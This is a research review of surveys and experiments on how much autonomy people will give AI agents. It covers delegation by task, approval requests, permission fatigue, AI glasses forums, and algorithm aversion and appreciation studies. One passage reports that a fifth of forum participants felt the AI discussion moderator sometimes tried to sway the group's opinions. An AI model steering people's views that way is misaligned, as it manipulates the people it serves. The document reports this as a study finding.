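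Privacy concern had no detectable effect of its own (coefficient 0.003, 95% confidence interval −0.036 to 0.043), although people worried about privacy most in mental health and personal finance and least in learning. Even at the lower end of that interval, going from no concern to extreme concern would reduce preference by only 0.14 points. Privacy worries could still affect delegation by making people trust the AI less. The model compares people with equal trust, so it would count that effect under trust.

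Participants who wanted at least some AI involvement described in their own words how it should work. They asked for help or suggestions in 66% of usable answers and asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself in 48%, with about a quarter of answers containing both requests. They asked the AI to do the work itself in 77% of answers about scheduling appointments, but asked for support or collaboration in 92% of those about emotional distress. One participant wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and then provide proof of the cancellation.

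Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and humans keep authority over important decisions. Some answers clearly fit this, but only 9% of respondents explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final decision. Others may have taken that control for granted, or not mentioned it because the question was about how the AI should do the job.

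The people in this sample like AI much more than the public does. Of these AI users, 62% had a positive attitude towards AI, whereas only 10% of Pew's respondents were more excited than concerned about its growing use. In the sample, 54% used chatbots or similar tools at least once a day, compared with 27% of adults who used AI daily in the Rutgers survey. The averages are therefore almost certainly too high for the American public. The ranking of the areas is more likely to hold, but people who avoid AI might rank them differently.

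### Delegation at work

Wheeler and colleagues' main question closely resembles one in an earlier study of paid work, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025). That study asked 1,500 American workers how much they wanted AI to do tasks from their own jobs, again supposing that it could do them completely. It covered 844 tasks that can be done on a computer, across 104 occupations. The average answer was above the midpoint of the scale for 46% of the tasks, which does not mean that 46% of workers want automation. Only 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more out of 5, and only 6% averaged 2 or less.

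Workers most often wanted automation to free up time for more valuable work. They were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (correlation −0.28) or when they feared for their jobs (−0.22). Both correlations are modest, and the researchers may have strengthened them by asking about enjoyment and job security just before the main question. In arts, design and media, workers wanted to automate only 17% of tasks. Several said they would happily use AI for tedious parts of a project but wanted to create the work themselves.

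Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts which tasks AI could already do. The experts' ratings correlated only weakly (0.17) with what workers wanted. The ratings describe AI in early 2025 and are out of date, but the weak correlation suggests that workers weren't simply refusing to hand over whatever AI did badly at the time.

The study's Human Agency Scale runs from AI handling a task entirely on its own to a human being essential throughout. Equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and for nearly half the tasks workers chose more human involvement than experts did. Shao and colleagues interpret the difference as workers wanting more control than is technically necessary. But the question was how much collaboration "would be needed" to complete the task effectively, so workers may just have had a lower opinion of AI's abilities than the experts did.

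Software developers know AI's abilities better than most people, but they still usually want to approve its work. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 448 Microsoft developers about where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they didn't want it to handle. Three AI models sorted 1,535 answers by the highest level of autonomy the developer would accept, and two researchers checked a sample and agreed almost perfectly with the models. In 74% of answers, the most autonomy developers would accept was for AI to produce work that takes effect only after they approve it. In 10%, they would let AI go ahead unless they vetoed it, and in 16% they accepted full automation.

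The amount of autonomy developers would accept varied with the type of work. Compared with writing and fixing code, the odds of accepting more autonomy were 67% higher for testing, code review and security. They were 58% lower for design and planning, and 67% lower for a group of activities that includes mentoring, learning and communication. Developers who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. Those who saw a task as part of their professional identity were less willing to let AI decide without their approval. Developers were more willing to let it do so when a task was mentally demanding.

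Developers often disagreed about how much autonomy to give AI on the same work, for reasons the study did not measure. The type of work, developers' feelings about it and measured traits such as AI experience explained only 7% of the variation in the autonomy they would accept. Accounting for other lasting differences between individual developers raised this to 49%.

Microsoft sells AI tools, and the researchers left out developers with no AI experience, so the respondents may be unusually open to autonomy. The researchers also dropped 412 people whose written answers had no real content, which probably removed many without strong views. A survey from outside Microsoft had a similar result. eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss* reports that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in May 2026. Agent use had nearly doubled in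 a year to 59%, but 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

### What the refused tasks have in common

People might refuse to hand a task to AI because the stakes are high, a mistake can't be undone, someone could get hurt, or the AI would be judging a person rather than serving one. These features are hard to separate. A plane crash, for example, is serious, irreversible and physically dangerous. None of these studies varied the features one at a time, so the best evidence comes from comparing tasks that differ mainly in one of them.

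YouGov's survey of workers is good evidence that stakes matter. Sixty-one percent definitely would not let AI decide on layoffs, compared with 49% for raises and promotions and 42% for performance evaluations. In each case AI judges an employee and nobody gets physically hurt, but refusal rises with how much the employee could lose. Respondents may care mostly about the stakes for themselves. More people refused to let AI fly a plane they were on than to let it choose military targets and fire, even though weapons are designed to kill. Few respondents expect to be a military target.

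Stakes don't explain every preference. A mortgage is the largest debt many people ever take on, yet loan decisions were among the most acceptable tasks in YouGov's poll. EY (2026) found that 30% of consumers would like AI to take the lead on home security but only 21% on scheduling appointments, where a mistake usually does much less harm. Wheeler and colleagues found that how much a task affected participants' long-term well-being or identity had no independent effect. That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because their model holds trust constant and people may trust AI less when a mistake would do them more harm.

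Reversibility explains these preferences less well. YouGov's respondents were most accepting of AI handling messages and negotiating purchases, even though nobody can fully take back a message once it has been read, and a signed contract for a car can be hard to escape. An employer can usually reconsider a job application, yet 55% definitely refused to let AI decide on theirs. The job question isn't an entirely fair test, because "without any human review" rules out the appeal that would make a rejection reversible. The Microsoft developers' answers support the idea more. Some wanted AI to stay in a supporting role in design because an early mistake can derail a whole project, whereas testing already involves checking the results.

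Physical danger may be enough to make people refuse to hand a task to AI, but they also refuse tasks without it. In YouGov's poll, between 57% and 65% of respondents definitely refused each task where AI could easily get someone hurt or killed, and refusal was just as common for layoffs and legal disputes.

The evidence is mixed on whether people object more to AI when it judges them. A lawyer serves a client and an employer judges an applicant, but the same share of YouGov's respondents, 55%, definitely refused AI in each role. Judgement may matter more for whether people want AI involved at all. At least 45% of Rutgers' respondents wanted no AI in deciding who gets priority for a medical procedure, while only 14% of Quinnipiac's wanted no AI in reading scans. Both tasks are medically serious, but setting priorities determines who must wait, while reading a scan helps the patient. Quinnipiac's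 respondents also had to assume that the AI was more accurate, which probably explains part of the difference. Pew's respondents, however, were fairly relaxed about AI that looks for benefit fraud or identifies suspects, perhaps because they pictured a human investigating before anything happened to the person.

Of these four features, the respondent's own stakes best explain refusals to let AI decide alone. None of the four explains why faith and matchmaking are at the bottom of Pew's list, why developers keep mentoring for themselves, or why artists don't want AI to create their work. In these cases, much of what people value seems to be that a human takes part. This fits the fixed-limits view, but it supports a limit around human relationships and creative work better than one around every decision that involves judging a person. Not everyone holds even that narrower limit. In one poll,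 69% of parents said they definitely wouldn't let AI be their child's main friend, while 10% of adults said they had an ongoing friendship with a chatbot.

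## Whether asking for approval makes AI agents acceptable

On the safeguards view, people refuse autonomous AI mainly because they couldn't stop its mistakes, so far more of them should accept an agent that asks before it acts. That would explain why about eight in ten participants in the sixth round of Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project's international consultation, preferred agents that ask first in high-stakes situations. But when Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) asked 319 Americans about AI glasses that request permission before recording, fewer than half were in favour.

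### Eight in ten, or fewer than half

A majority of the Global Dialogues participants used AI every day, whereas 58% of the people in the glasses forum spent no time using it for work or school. The Collective Intelligence Project runs its *Global Dialogues* rounds with Remesh, a group discussion platform, and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In reply to a reader who couldn't find the methods for round six, the organisation wrote that it had surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries in a "stratified representative sample". Even with quotas, this is an opt-in sample, so "eight in ten" doesn't describe the world's population.

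The wording of the questions may matter more. The Collective Intelligence Project's paraphrase of its question gives handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics as examples of high stakes. The drawback of being asked was slower performance, which is minor if the user can do something else in the meantime. In the glasses forum, the AI would "interrupt my experience to ask me for permission first", which sounds much more annoying, so someone could easily accept a slow agent but not one that keeps interrupting her. People also seem more likely to say they want an agent to ask for approval when a pollster suggests it, since few of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents brought it up in their own words.

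In round six, 94% of people who use AI daily for work wanted a person to step in when it makes an error. Unfamiliarity with AI is unlikely to explain this, since they use it every day. But almost anyone would want help after a mistake, and reviewing an error afterwards is different from approving an action in advance. A customer might want to reach a human when an agent books the wrong hotel and still be happy for it to book without asking. Very few participants had handed any financial task to AI, so their answers about money are mostly guesses about how they would feel.

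### Three ways to control AI glasses

The glasses forum is useful because participants rated three levels of control, both before and after they had discussed them.

| What the glasses would do | Support before | Support after | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide alone what to record | 18.2% | 16.0% | 72.7% |
| Work out what to record, but ask permission first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 32.9% |
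| Record only when the wearer tells them to | 72.5% | 85.5% | 3.4% |

Participants rated each option separately, so many supported more than one. After the discussions, support for asking permission was 30 points higher than support for letting the AI decide alone, so approval clearly matters to people. With 319 participants, the margin of error is at least 5.5 points, so support for asking first could be slightly above half, but it is still far below support for glasses that do nothing until told.

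This is hard to explain on a simple version of the safeguards view, because a wearer who can refuse every recording can prevent a bad one just as well as a wearer who starts each recording herself. One explanation is that permission comes too late to protect privacy, since the glasses have to monitor everything to detect when to request it. Another is that the wearer's approval doesn't help the people around her. Participants worried about disrespecting others who "may not want to be captured", and nobody asks these bystanders for permission.

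The rise from 41% to 46% also doesn't show that discussion made people more supportive of asking first. Many participants who started with no opinion formed one, and they divided much like everyone else. Among people with an opinion, support was 48.5% before discussion (41.3 ÷ 85.1) and 48.1% after (46.0 ÷ 95.6). By the same calculation, support for full control by the wearer rose from 81% to 87%.

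Participants then imagined a world ten years from now in which AI glasses are common. After deliberation, 16.2% supported glasses that decide alone, almost exactly the same as for the present day, and 40.5% supported glasses that ask first. If people were reluctant mostly because the glasses are new, they should have been more willing to let the AI act in this scenario. The result is only modest evidence against that explanation, because people are not very good at predicting how they will feel in ten years.

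Participants did accept recording without permission in some cases. They liked glasses that switch themselves on in an emergency, when the wearer may be unable to answer a request. They also thought glasses could help disabled people interpret their surroundings without constantly asking them for permission. A blind person who uses the glasses to read signs aloud would otherwise have to approve every sign, which could make the product useless to her, even though approval requests are only a minor nuisance for most wearers.

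Whose permission people want depends on the setting. 83.5% of participants thought wearers should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in private settings, and 67.9% thought so for public ones. For workplaces and schools, only 49.4% supported leaving it to the wearer, while 80.4% wanted the workplace or school to decide. So participants didn't always think the user's consent was enough. Oddly, they mostly trusted wearers to decide in public even though they worried about bystanders.

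### How a forum runs, and who runs it

Meta's forums are deliberative polls held online. According to Meta, the company chooses the topic, and polling firms and the Stanford lab recruit a representative sample in each country. Participants study the briefing, then meet by video in groups of eight to ten. Those who need a device, an internet connection or childcare get help obtaining it.

Software moderates the groups by managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet people to talk, stepping in when someone is rude and moving the group on to the next proposal. Near the end of each discussion, it helps the group write questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another.

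In the glasses forum, the share of participants who could say what an AI "hallucination" is rose from 38% to 55%, but only 13% could identify the kind of data that language models use, about the same as before. 20% of participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, which is a concern when the moderator is an AI system. The lab's report compares the opinions of participants and a control group before the event but gives no figures for how the control group's views changed, so news or other outside events could have caused some of the shifts in participants' views.

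The lab used the same method and platform for the Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents. Participants were cautious about agents handling medical and financial tasks, but more open to it if there were privacy protections or final approval. Meta adds that they supported agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks. They also consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an AI agent, which protects the people an agent interacts with as well as its user.

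This is the most direct support for the safeguards view, since the same people who hesitated over serious tasks became more willing once they had a say. But neither Meta nor the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gives the size of the increase in its summary, and either privacy protection or approval could account for most of it. The glasses forum suggests that approval can add a lot of support and still leave most people unconvinced, though filming strangers differs from paying a bill. The lab's associate director, Alice Siu, said a second industry-wide forum would follow later in 2026, with more companies and a wider scope.

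Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash, Meta and Microsoft convened the first forum, and some of them have a commercial reason to like its result. Meta looks for topics with several possible solutions, which suits comparing designs better than asking whether people want agents at all. Siu herself has argued for giving agents more autonomy step by step, in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026). She and her co-authors hope that such forums will help society move towards "AI-enabled collaboration rather than resistance or fear".

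None of this shows that anyone skewed the results, and the glasses forum's result was unfavorable to Meta, which sells AI glasses. But the Industry-Wide Forum and Global Dialogues are less independent of each other than they appear. The Collective Intelligence Project developed round six of Global Dialogues in close partnership with the forum and was one of the groups that vetted the forum's briefing. Their shared finding that people want agents to ask first is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two.

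### How often people want an agent to ask

At an earlier Meta forum, in October 2024, about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed topics including whether an AI should remember what a user has done and liked. Stanford FSI reports that participants preferred to make active choices about this, rather than have the AI remember by default or ask them only once. They also wanted AI to ask clarifying questions before producing anything.

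People who want to make active choices may not want constant requests for approval. Someone might change a memory setting twice a year, while an agent that runs errands could need a decision every few minutes. Clarifying questions also differ from requests for approval because they help the agent understand the job before it starts. After deliberating, fewer participants agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive, so wanting a say didn't make them dislike agents that take the initiative.

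*Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (Zepf, Stampf and colleagues, 2026) measured preferences about AI agents in cars in more detail. Its 126 participants, all with driving licences and nearly all living in Germany, chose how much autonomy an agent should have over 14 functions, from adjusting the seat to overtaking. They could pick more than one level for a function, but usually picked one.

| Level | What it means | Share of all selections |
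|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user does it without help | 28% |
| 1 | The user does it, with suggestions from the system | 22% |
| 2 | The system does it after the user approves | 26% |
| 3 | The system does it unless the user vetoes it | 12% |
| 4 | The system does it | 12% |

The average preference for 11 of the 14 functions fell between levels 1 (suggestions) and 2 (approval). These averages reflect wide disagreement among drivers more than a shared preference for an agent that proposes actions and waits for approval. The most common single choice was no help at all, while nearly a quarter of selections were for levels at which the system needs no approval.

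A veto was hardly more popular than full autonomy. Microsoft's developers also chose a veto less often than either approval or full automation when they described how much autonomy they would accept. This is a little surprising, because a veto lets the user stop a mistake and takes less attention than approval. Perhaps people don't trust themselves to notice a mistake in time, or they feel that a veto leaves the decision to the system while approval leaves it to them. If the second explanation is right, people want approval partly for its own sake and not only to prevent mistakes.

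Fear of mistakes also makes it hard to explain people's preferences for some individual functions. Participants wanted the agent to have slightly less autonomy over changing the song (1.11 on average) than over overtaking the car in front (1.48), even though a bad overtaking manoeuvre can kill people and an unwanted song can be stopped by pressing a button. Starting a film scored lowest, at 0.53. Zepf and colleagues suggest that people want less autonomy for things they don't normally do while driving, such as watching a film, but that can't explain the score for changing the song. The simplest explanation is that people like choosing their own music, so an agent that asks permission to change the song is still offering to do something they would rather do themselves.

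Risk still had some effect. People who chose more autonomy for a function tended to rate it as less dangerous, less likely to embarrass them and less intrusive on their privacy. Statistical models using ratings like these could roughly rank functions that were not in their training data (the correlations with people's average preferences were between 0.61 and 0.73). But they predicted an individual's answers only slightly better than a rule that picks every level.

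One reason is that people differ so much. Differences between functions accounted for only 20% of the variation in preferred autonomy, and differences between people accounted for another 20%. The remaining 60% was a mixture of noise and individual tastes, such as one driver letting the agent adjust the temperature but not the seat, and another preferring the reverse. A manufacturer that picks one approval rule for everybody will therefore annoy many customers. The participants were 31 on average and judged the functions without being given a situation, so the exact scores probably don't carry over to other drivers.

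### When a check is worth making

Approval takes time, and whether it is worth the trouble depends mostly on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose an agent gets a payment wrong 1% of the time, the user would catch 80% of those errors if it asked her, and an uncaught error costs $500. A check then saves on average

0.01 × 0.80 × $500 = $4.

If the check takes her 20 seconds and she values her time at $30 an hour, it costs $30 × 20 ÷ 3,600, or about 17 cents. If the most she could lose is $2, the check saves only 0.01 × 0.80 × $2 = 1.6 cents on average. With these numbers, she should want the agent to ask when the possible loss is above about $21.

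The calculation explains how someone can want an agent to ask before it moves her savings and still find it maddening when it asks about a bus ticket. The Collective Intelligence Project asked only about high-stakes situations, where checks are most clearly worthwhile, so its result is no reason to think that eight in ten people want agents to ask about everything.

The threshold would also rise as agents improve. If the error rate fell to 0.1%, a check would be worth making only for possible losses above about $208. The safeguards and familiarity views are compatible here, because people who care only about preventing losses should want fewer requests from a more reliable agent. People who want to approve a decision because it is theirs to make would not have this reason to want fewer requests.

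Users have less need to approve an agent's actions beforehand if they can undo its mistakes. If an agent buys the wrong $500 coat and the shop takes it back for $10 postage, the user loses $10, and approving the purchase first isn't worth the trouble. Three-quarters of the participants in Global Dialogues thought automatic refunds were very important when an AI makes a financial mistake. A refund reduces the user's loss without taking up her time, but somebody else then pays for the mistake.

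The sums leave out anything without a price and any harm to other people. An agent that sends an angry email to the wrong colleague may do the colleague considerable harm without affecting its user. The user then has little reason to spend 20 seconds preventing it, even if the colleague would very much want her to. Participants in the 2024 forum noticed a version of this problem, finding it more acceptable for an agent to help with someone's real-life relationships when the other person knew about it.

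### Approving without reading

A catch rate of 80% depends on the user reading what she approves. After the fortieth request of the day, she may just click "yes". Consumer Reports' *The Future of Consumer-Authorized AI Agents* calls this problem "permission fatigue" and lists as an open question how to design robust permissions without causing it. The deliberative forums can't answer that question, because participants rated proposals for agents without having to respond to the requests.

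A hypothetical example shows how much the problem could matter. An agent takes 100 actions in a day. Two could lose $500 each, the other 98 could lose $2 each, and every action has a 1% chance of error. A user who reads the approval requests spends 20 seconds on each and catches 80% of errors, while a user who clicks through spends two seconds on each and catches 10%.

| Arrangement | Cost of her time | Expected loss from errors | Total |
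|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never asks | $0 | $11.96 | $11.96 |
| It asks about the two large actions and she reads both requests | $0.33 | $3.96 | $4.29 |
| It asks about everything and she reads every request | $16.67 | $2.39 | $19.06 |
| It asks about everything and she clicks through | $1.67 | $10.76 | $12.43 |

Asking about everything is the worst arrangement if she reads the requests, because reading them takes over half an hour a day. If she approves them without reading, she ends up slightly worse off than if the agent had never asked, and she may also believe that she is in control. The catch rates are assumptions, and different rates would change the totals. But asking only about the large actions would still be the best of the four arrangements as long as she catches a reasonable share of the errors in them.

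The way people use real agents suggests that many find it tiresome to approve every step. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer steps but interrupt more often, so they have largely replaced approval with supervision. This is better than approving requests without reading them, because it doesn't give the false impression that someone has checked each step. It is less clear that supervision would work for someone whose agent pays bills while she sleeps. The Claude Code figures don't show how carefully people read the requests they still approve.

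Even a careful reader can approve a mistake if the request leaves out the important part. Cheng and colleagues describe a food-ordering agent that fails to account for a customer's allergy, with serious medical consequences. One possible cause is that the underlying model left the allergy out when it summarised the order. If the customer had to approve that summary, she would see the dish she wanted at the right price and would probably say yes. Her chance of catching an error therefore depends on what the agent shows her as well as how tired she is.

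Cheng and colleagues propose that large transactions and clinical recommendations should automatically trigger human review, while agents handle frequent, low-risk tasks alone. As an agent proves reliable, people would check it less often, but a human would have to approve each increase in autonomy, and spot checks would continue. This fits the arithmetic well and probably also fits what the forum participants wanted. But it gives a great deal of power to whoever decides what counts as high risk. A company that loses sales when customers pause to review a purchase has a reason to set the threshold too high.

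Asking for approval can also shift blame from the company to the user. Most participants in Global Dialogues held the builders of AI primarily responsible for it, ahead of users and regulators. But if a customer approves an agent's payment, the company can argue that she agreed to it. Her agreement doesn't mean much if she presses "approve" a hundred times a day.

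## What experiments on algorithm aversion and appreciation show

People lose nothing by telling a pollster they would never rely on an algorithm, even if it would have done better than they did. Psychologists have put money at stake by paying people for accurate predictions and letting them decide whether to use an algorithm's. Two of the best-known results seem to contradict each other, since one suggests that people avoid algorithms and the other that they prefer them. Differences in what participants knew about the algorithm and what they were comparing it with explain most of the conflict. Applying the results to agents that act is harder, because the experiments used simple statistical models that make forecasts.

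### Losing faith after a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers. Participants read eight facts about each of a set of real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the applicant's later success as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model also predicted each applicant's percentile from the same facts.

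The researchers randomly split participants into four groups. One group watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the correct answer after each. Another made 15 predictions themselves, also with feedback, a third saw both sets, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then had to choose either their own predictions or the model's for all of the next ten applicants. The chosen predictions paid a bonus of one dollar each time they fell within five percentiles of the truth.

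The model missed by an average of 22 percentiles, compared with 27 for the participants. People who had watched it were still less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat them. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not make people significantly less willing to rely on their own judgement.

People who watched the model learned how poor it was, though they still overestimated it. It would have earned the average participant $1.78 out of a possible $10, so fewer than two in ten of its predictions came close enough to pay. The control group guessed that 47% would, and people who had watched only the model guessed 28%. But this does not easily justify their bets. Those who had watched both forecasters guessed that the model would come close 37% of the time and that they themselves would 32% of the time, yet across the five experiments in the paper, people who had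 seen the model at work mostly bet on the human.

The pattern also held when participants predicted how American states ranked by the number of departing airline passengers, a task in which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In the larger of two experiments on this task, with 1,036 people recruited online, the control group expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. Among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be perfect, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. In this group, at least, the reaction was milder than the word "aversion" suggests.

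In the last experiment, 354 people chose between the model and an earlier participant's judgement rather than their own. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were again less likely to choose it, but overall people chose it more often than when the alternative was their own judgement. So some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is probably people's confidence in themselves.

These results are hard to reconcile with the familiarity view, because experience lowered trust, but they may not apply to an agent that rarely makes mistakes. Business success is hard to predict, so even the better forecaster kept making visible mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues presume that a large enough advantage would overcome people's reluctance. An agent that books the right train 99 times out of 100 gives its user little reason to distrust it. Dietvorst and colleagues also expect people to be more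 willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. The errors of an agent working in the background are often hidden, so its user may keep trusting it only because she hasn't noticed them.

### A small say in the forecast

The same three researchers then looked for a way to keep people using an imperfect model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), they told participants that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then had them predict how 20 high-school students ranked on a maths test. Depending on their group, people who chose the model either had to accept its forecasts unchanged or could adjust them within limits. The researchers ran one experiment in a laboratory with 288 people and another online with 816.

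| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 | 73% | not tested |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |

The size of the allowed change made hardly any difference to acceptance. Letting people move a forecast by up to two percentiles raised acceptance by about 20 points, even though such a small change could barely reduce the average error of 17.5 percentiles. On average, people moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles.

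These participants seem to have valued having some say, whatever it achieved. If they had wanted control in order to prevent mistakes, they should have cared how much of it they got. The people who discussed Meta's AI glasses were much harder to satisfy with a partial say, perhaps because the glasses affected other people's privacy, while the forecasts affected only a small bonus. Still, the result suggests that acceptance is not a reliable sign that a safeguard works, because a company could win customers over with a control that barely protects them.

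People want some control over forecasts from other people as well as from algorithms. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, being able to adjust forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who used an algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who used another participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%, almost the same increase. More people used the algorithm than another participant's forecasts, whether or not they could make adjustments.

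Another experiment tested whether 818 people would keep using the model after learning how large the errors had been. In the first round, the researchers assigned some people to use the model's forecasts unaltered and let others adjust them. Everyone then saw their results and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Over 80% of every group chose to use the model in some way. Of those who had been allowed to adjust the forecasts, 30% chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use the forecasts unaltered.

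So having some control may make people more willing to give it up, which would fit the familiarity view. But the explanation may be more mundane. People who had to use the model's forecasts made none of their own, so they never learned how inaccurate theirs would have been. In the second round, people who relied on their own judgement missed by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for people who adjusted the model freely, 18.2 for the model alone and 17.9 for people who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles. People with limited control were therefore no less accurate on average than the model alone, although participants had chosen their own methods, which makes the comparison less exact.

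### More weight for an algorithm's advice

Both sets of experiments mostly measured an either-or choice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, instead measured how far people move towards advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and then makes a final estimate. The researchers calculate

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

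If a participant first estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and then gives a final estimate of 120, they have moved 20 of the possible 40, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

Everyone doing the same task got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others read that it came from people. Both descriptions were true for most tasks, because the advice was an average of many earlier participants' guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm.

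| Task | People compared | Weight when "people" gave the advice | Weight when "an algorithm" gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict songs' places in the charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict whether one stranger would like another | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess the man's weight again, with university participants | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

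In the photograph task, the advice was 163 pounds and the man weighed 164. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would, on average, have moved 9 pounds towards the advice if it came from an algorithm and 6 if it came from other people. The difference is modest, but it appeared in every row. The researchers also asked 119 academics, mostly from a mailing list on judgement and decision-making, to predict the result of the matchmaking task, and they wrongly expected people to trust the algorithm less.

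People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still follow it too little. In a later experiment with 671 people, the advice came either from one randomly chosen participant or from an algorithm that combined the estimates of 314 people. For the best accuracy, people should give one stranger's estimate about as much weight as their own, or 0.5, and adopt the combined estimate outright, with a weight of 1. They gave the stranger 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34. The greater weight on the algorithm shows appreciation, but people still kept about two-thirds of the weight on their own less accurate guess. The same person can therefore show both appreciation and aversion in a single answer.

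Logg and colleagues also repeated the airline task from 2015, without showing anyone how the algorithm had performed. Of the participants choosing between the algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% based their bonus on the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. This fits the 2015 results, in which people who knew nothing about the model's record also tended to prefer it or have no clear preference, and aversion appeared once people had seen it err. Later writers who cited the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms overlooked this.

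Experts behaved differently when the researchers compared 70 professionals in American national security with 301 members of the public on four forecasting questions, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The professionals discounted advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. A person who resists an algorithm may therefore be resisting advice in general, and polls with questions only about AI can't be used to distinguish this from resistance to algorithms in particular.

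### Whose advice, and about what

These experiments compared an algorithm's advice with that of strangers who had no special knowledge. People favor algorithms less when the alternative is a friend or a doctor. Logg and colleagues point to older studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, and in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's advice to have an operation more often than a computer's. A doctor's advice may deserve more weight than a stranger's, so these results don't show an irrational dislike of machines.

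People's reliance on algorithms also depends on the task. In 2019, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people rely less on algorithms for tasks they see as subjective than for those they see as objective. The same year, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found that people resist medical AI partly because they fear it will neglect what is unique about them. Wheeler and colleagues think differences between tasks explain much of the conflict between aversion and appreciation.

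Subjectivity can't be the whole explanation, because Logg and colleagues' participants gave the algorithm more weight even when predicting whether one person would find another attractive, which is about as subjective as a task can be. The result is even more surprising given that two-thirds of Americans told Pew that AI should play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. The samples and dates differ, but people can probably hold that view and still change their guess when they see an algorithm's estimate, since Pew asked what AI should do and the experiment measured how people used its output once they had it.

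According to Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, Castelo and colleagues also proposed that the results differ because Logg and colleagues studied decisions for other people, from which participants feel more distant, while research on aversion studied decisions for oneself. This explanation may help with medical and consumer choices, but it does little to reconcile Logg's findings with Dietvorst's. Participants in both sets of studies mostly made predictions about strangers or public facts, and any reward went to the participants themselves.

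Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to fit these findings into one framework. They propose that people favour AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and that the task needs no personal treatment, and otherwise prefer a human. They tested this in a meta-analysis, pooling 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, coders rated each situation for how capable AI seemed and how much personal treatment the task required.

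People tend to prefer AI for estimating when an artist made a painting, a task that meets both conditions. Diagnosing skin cancer doesn't meet the second, because patients want someone to consider their own case, even if AI may be as good as a doctor. Running an experiment with human participants requires little personal treatment, but it doesn't meet the first condition because AI has not yet been shown to do it well.

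Qin and colleagues report their results as Cohen's *d*, the gap between the average response to AI and the average response to a human, divided by the spread of responses (the standard deviation). The value was 0.27 in AI's favour where both conditions held and −0.50 otherwise. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second. The framework clearly separates the cases, but people's responses still overlap a great deal.

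Unsurprisingly, people like AI better where it seems more capable. The condition about personal treatment may weaken as AI improves, depending on why people want such treatment. A patient who fears that software will treat her as an average case is worried about how well it works. Her objection could fade if an agent has read ten years of her medical records, since it may then know more about her case than a doctor with ten minutes to spare. Better records won't help a patient who wants a doctor to care about her. Researchers can't tell these two patients apart if they use a single rating for "personal treatment".

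The ratings also came from coders rather than participants, so it is hard to know whether people in a particular study thought the task was personal, or whether the coders rated it that way because people usually want a human to do it.

### What the averages hide

Two other meta-analyses from 2025 found mildly negative responses to AI on average. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 results from 119,358 people and found an average *d* of −0.15. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average of −0.21. These meta-analyses cover similar topics, so they probably share many studies and shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

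An effect of −0.15 is small. By the same bell-curve calculation, a response to AI would be more favorable than a response to a human about 46% of the time, compared with 50% if people were indifferent. But individual results in Li and colleagues' collection ranged from −2.04 to 1.53, and they calculate that about 93% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular use of AI. Zehnle and colleagues go further and argue that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it, a position close to the weak-opinions view.

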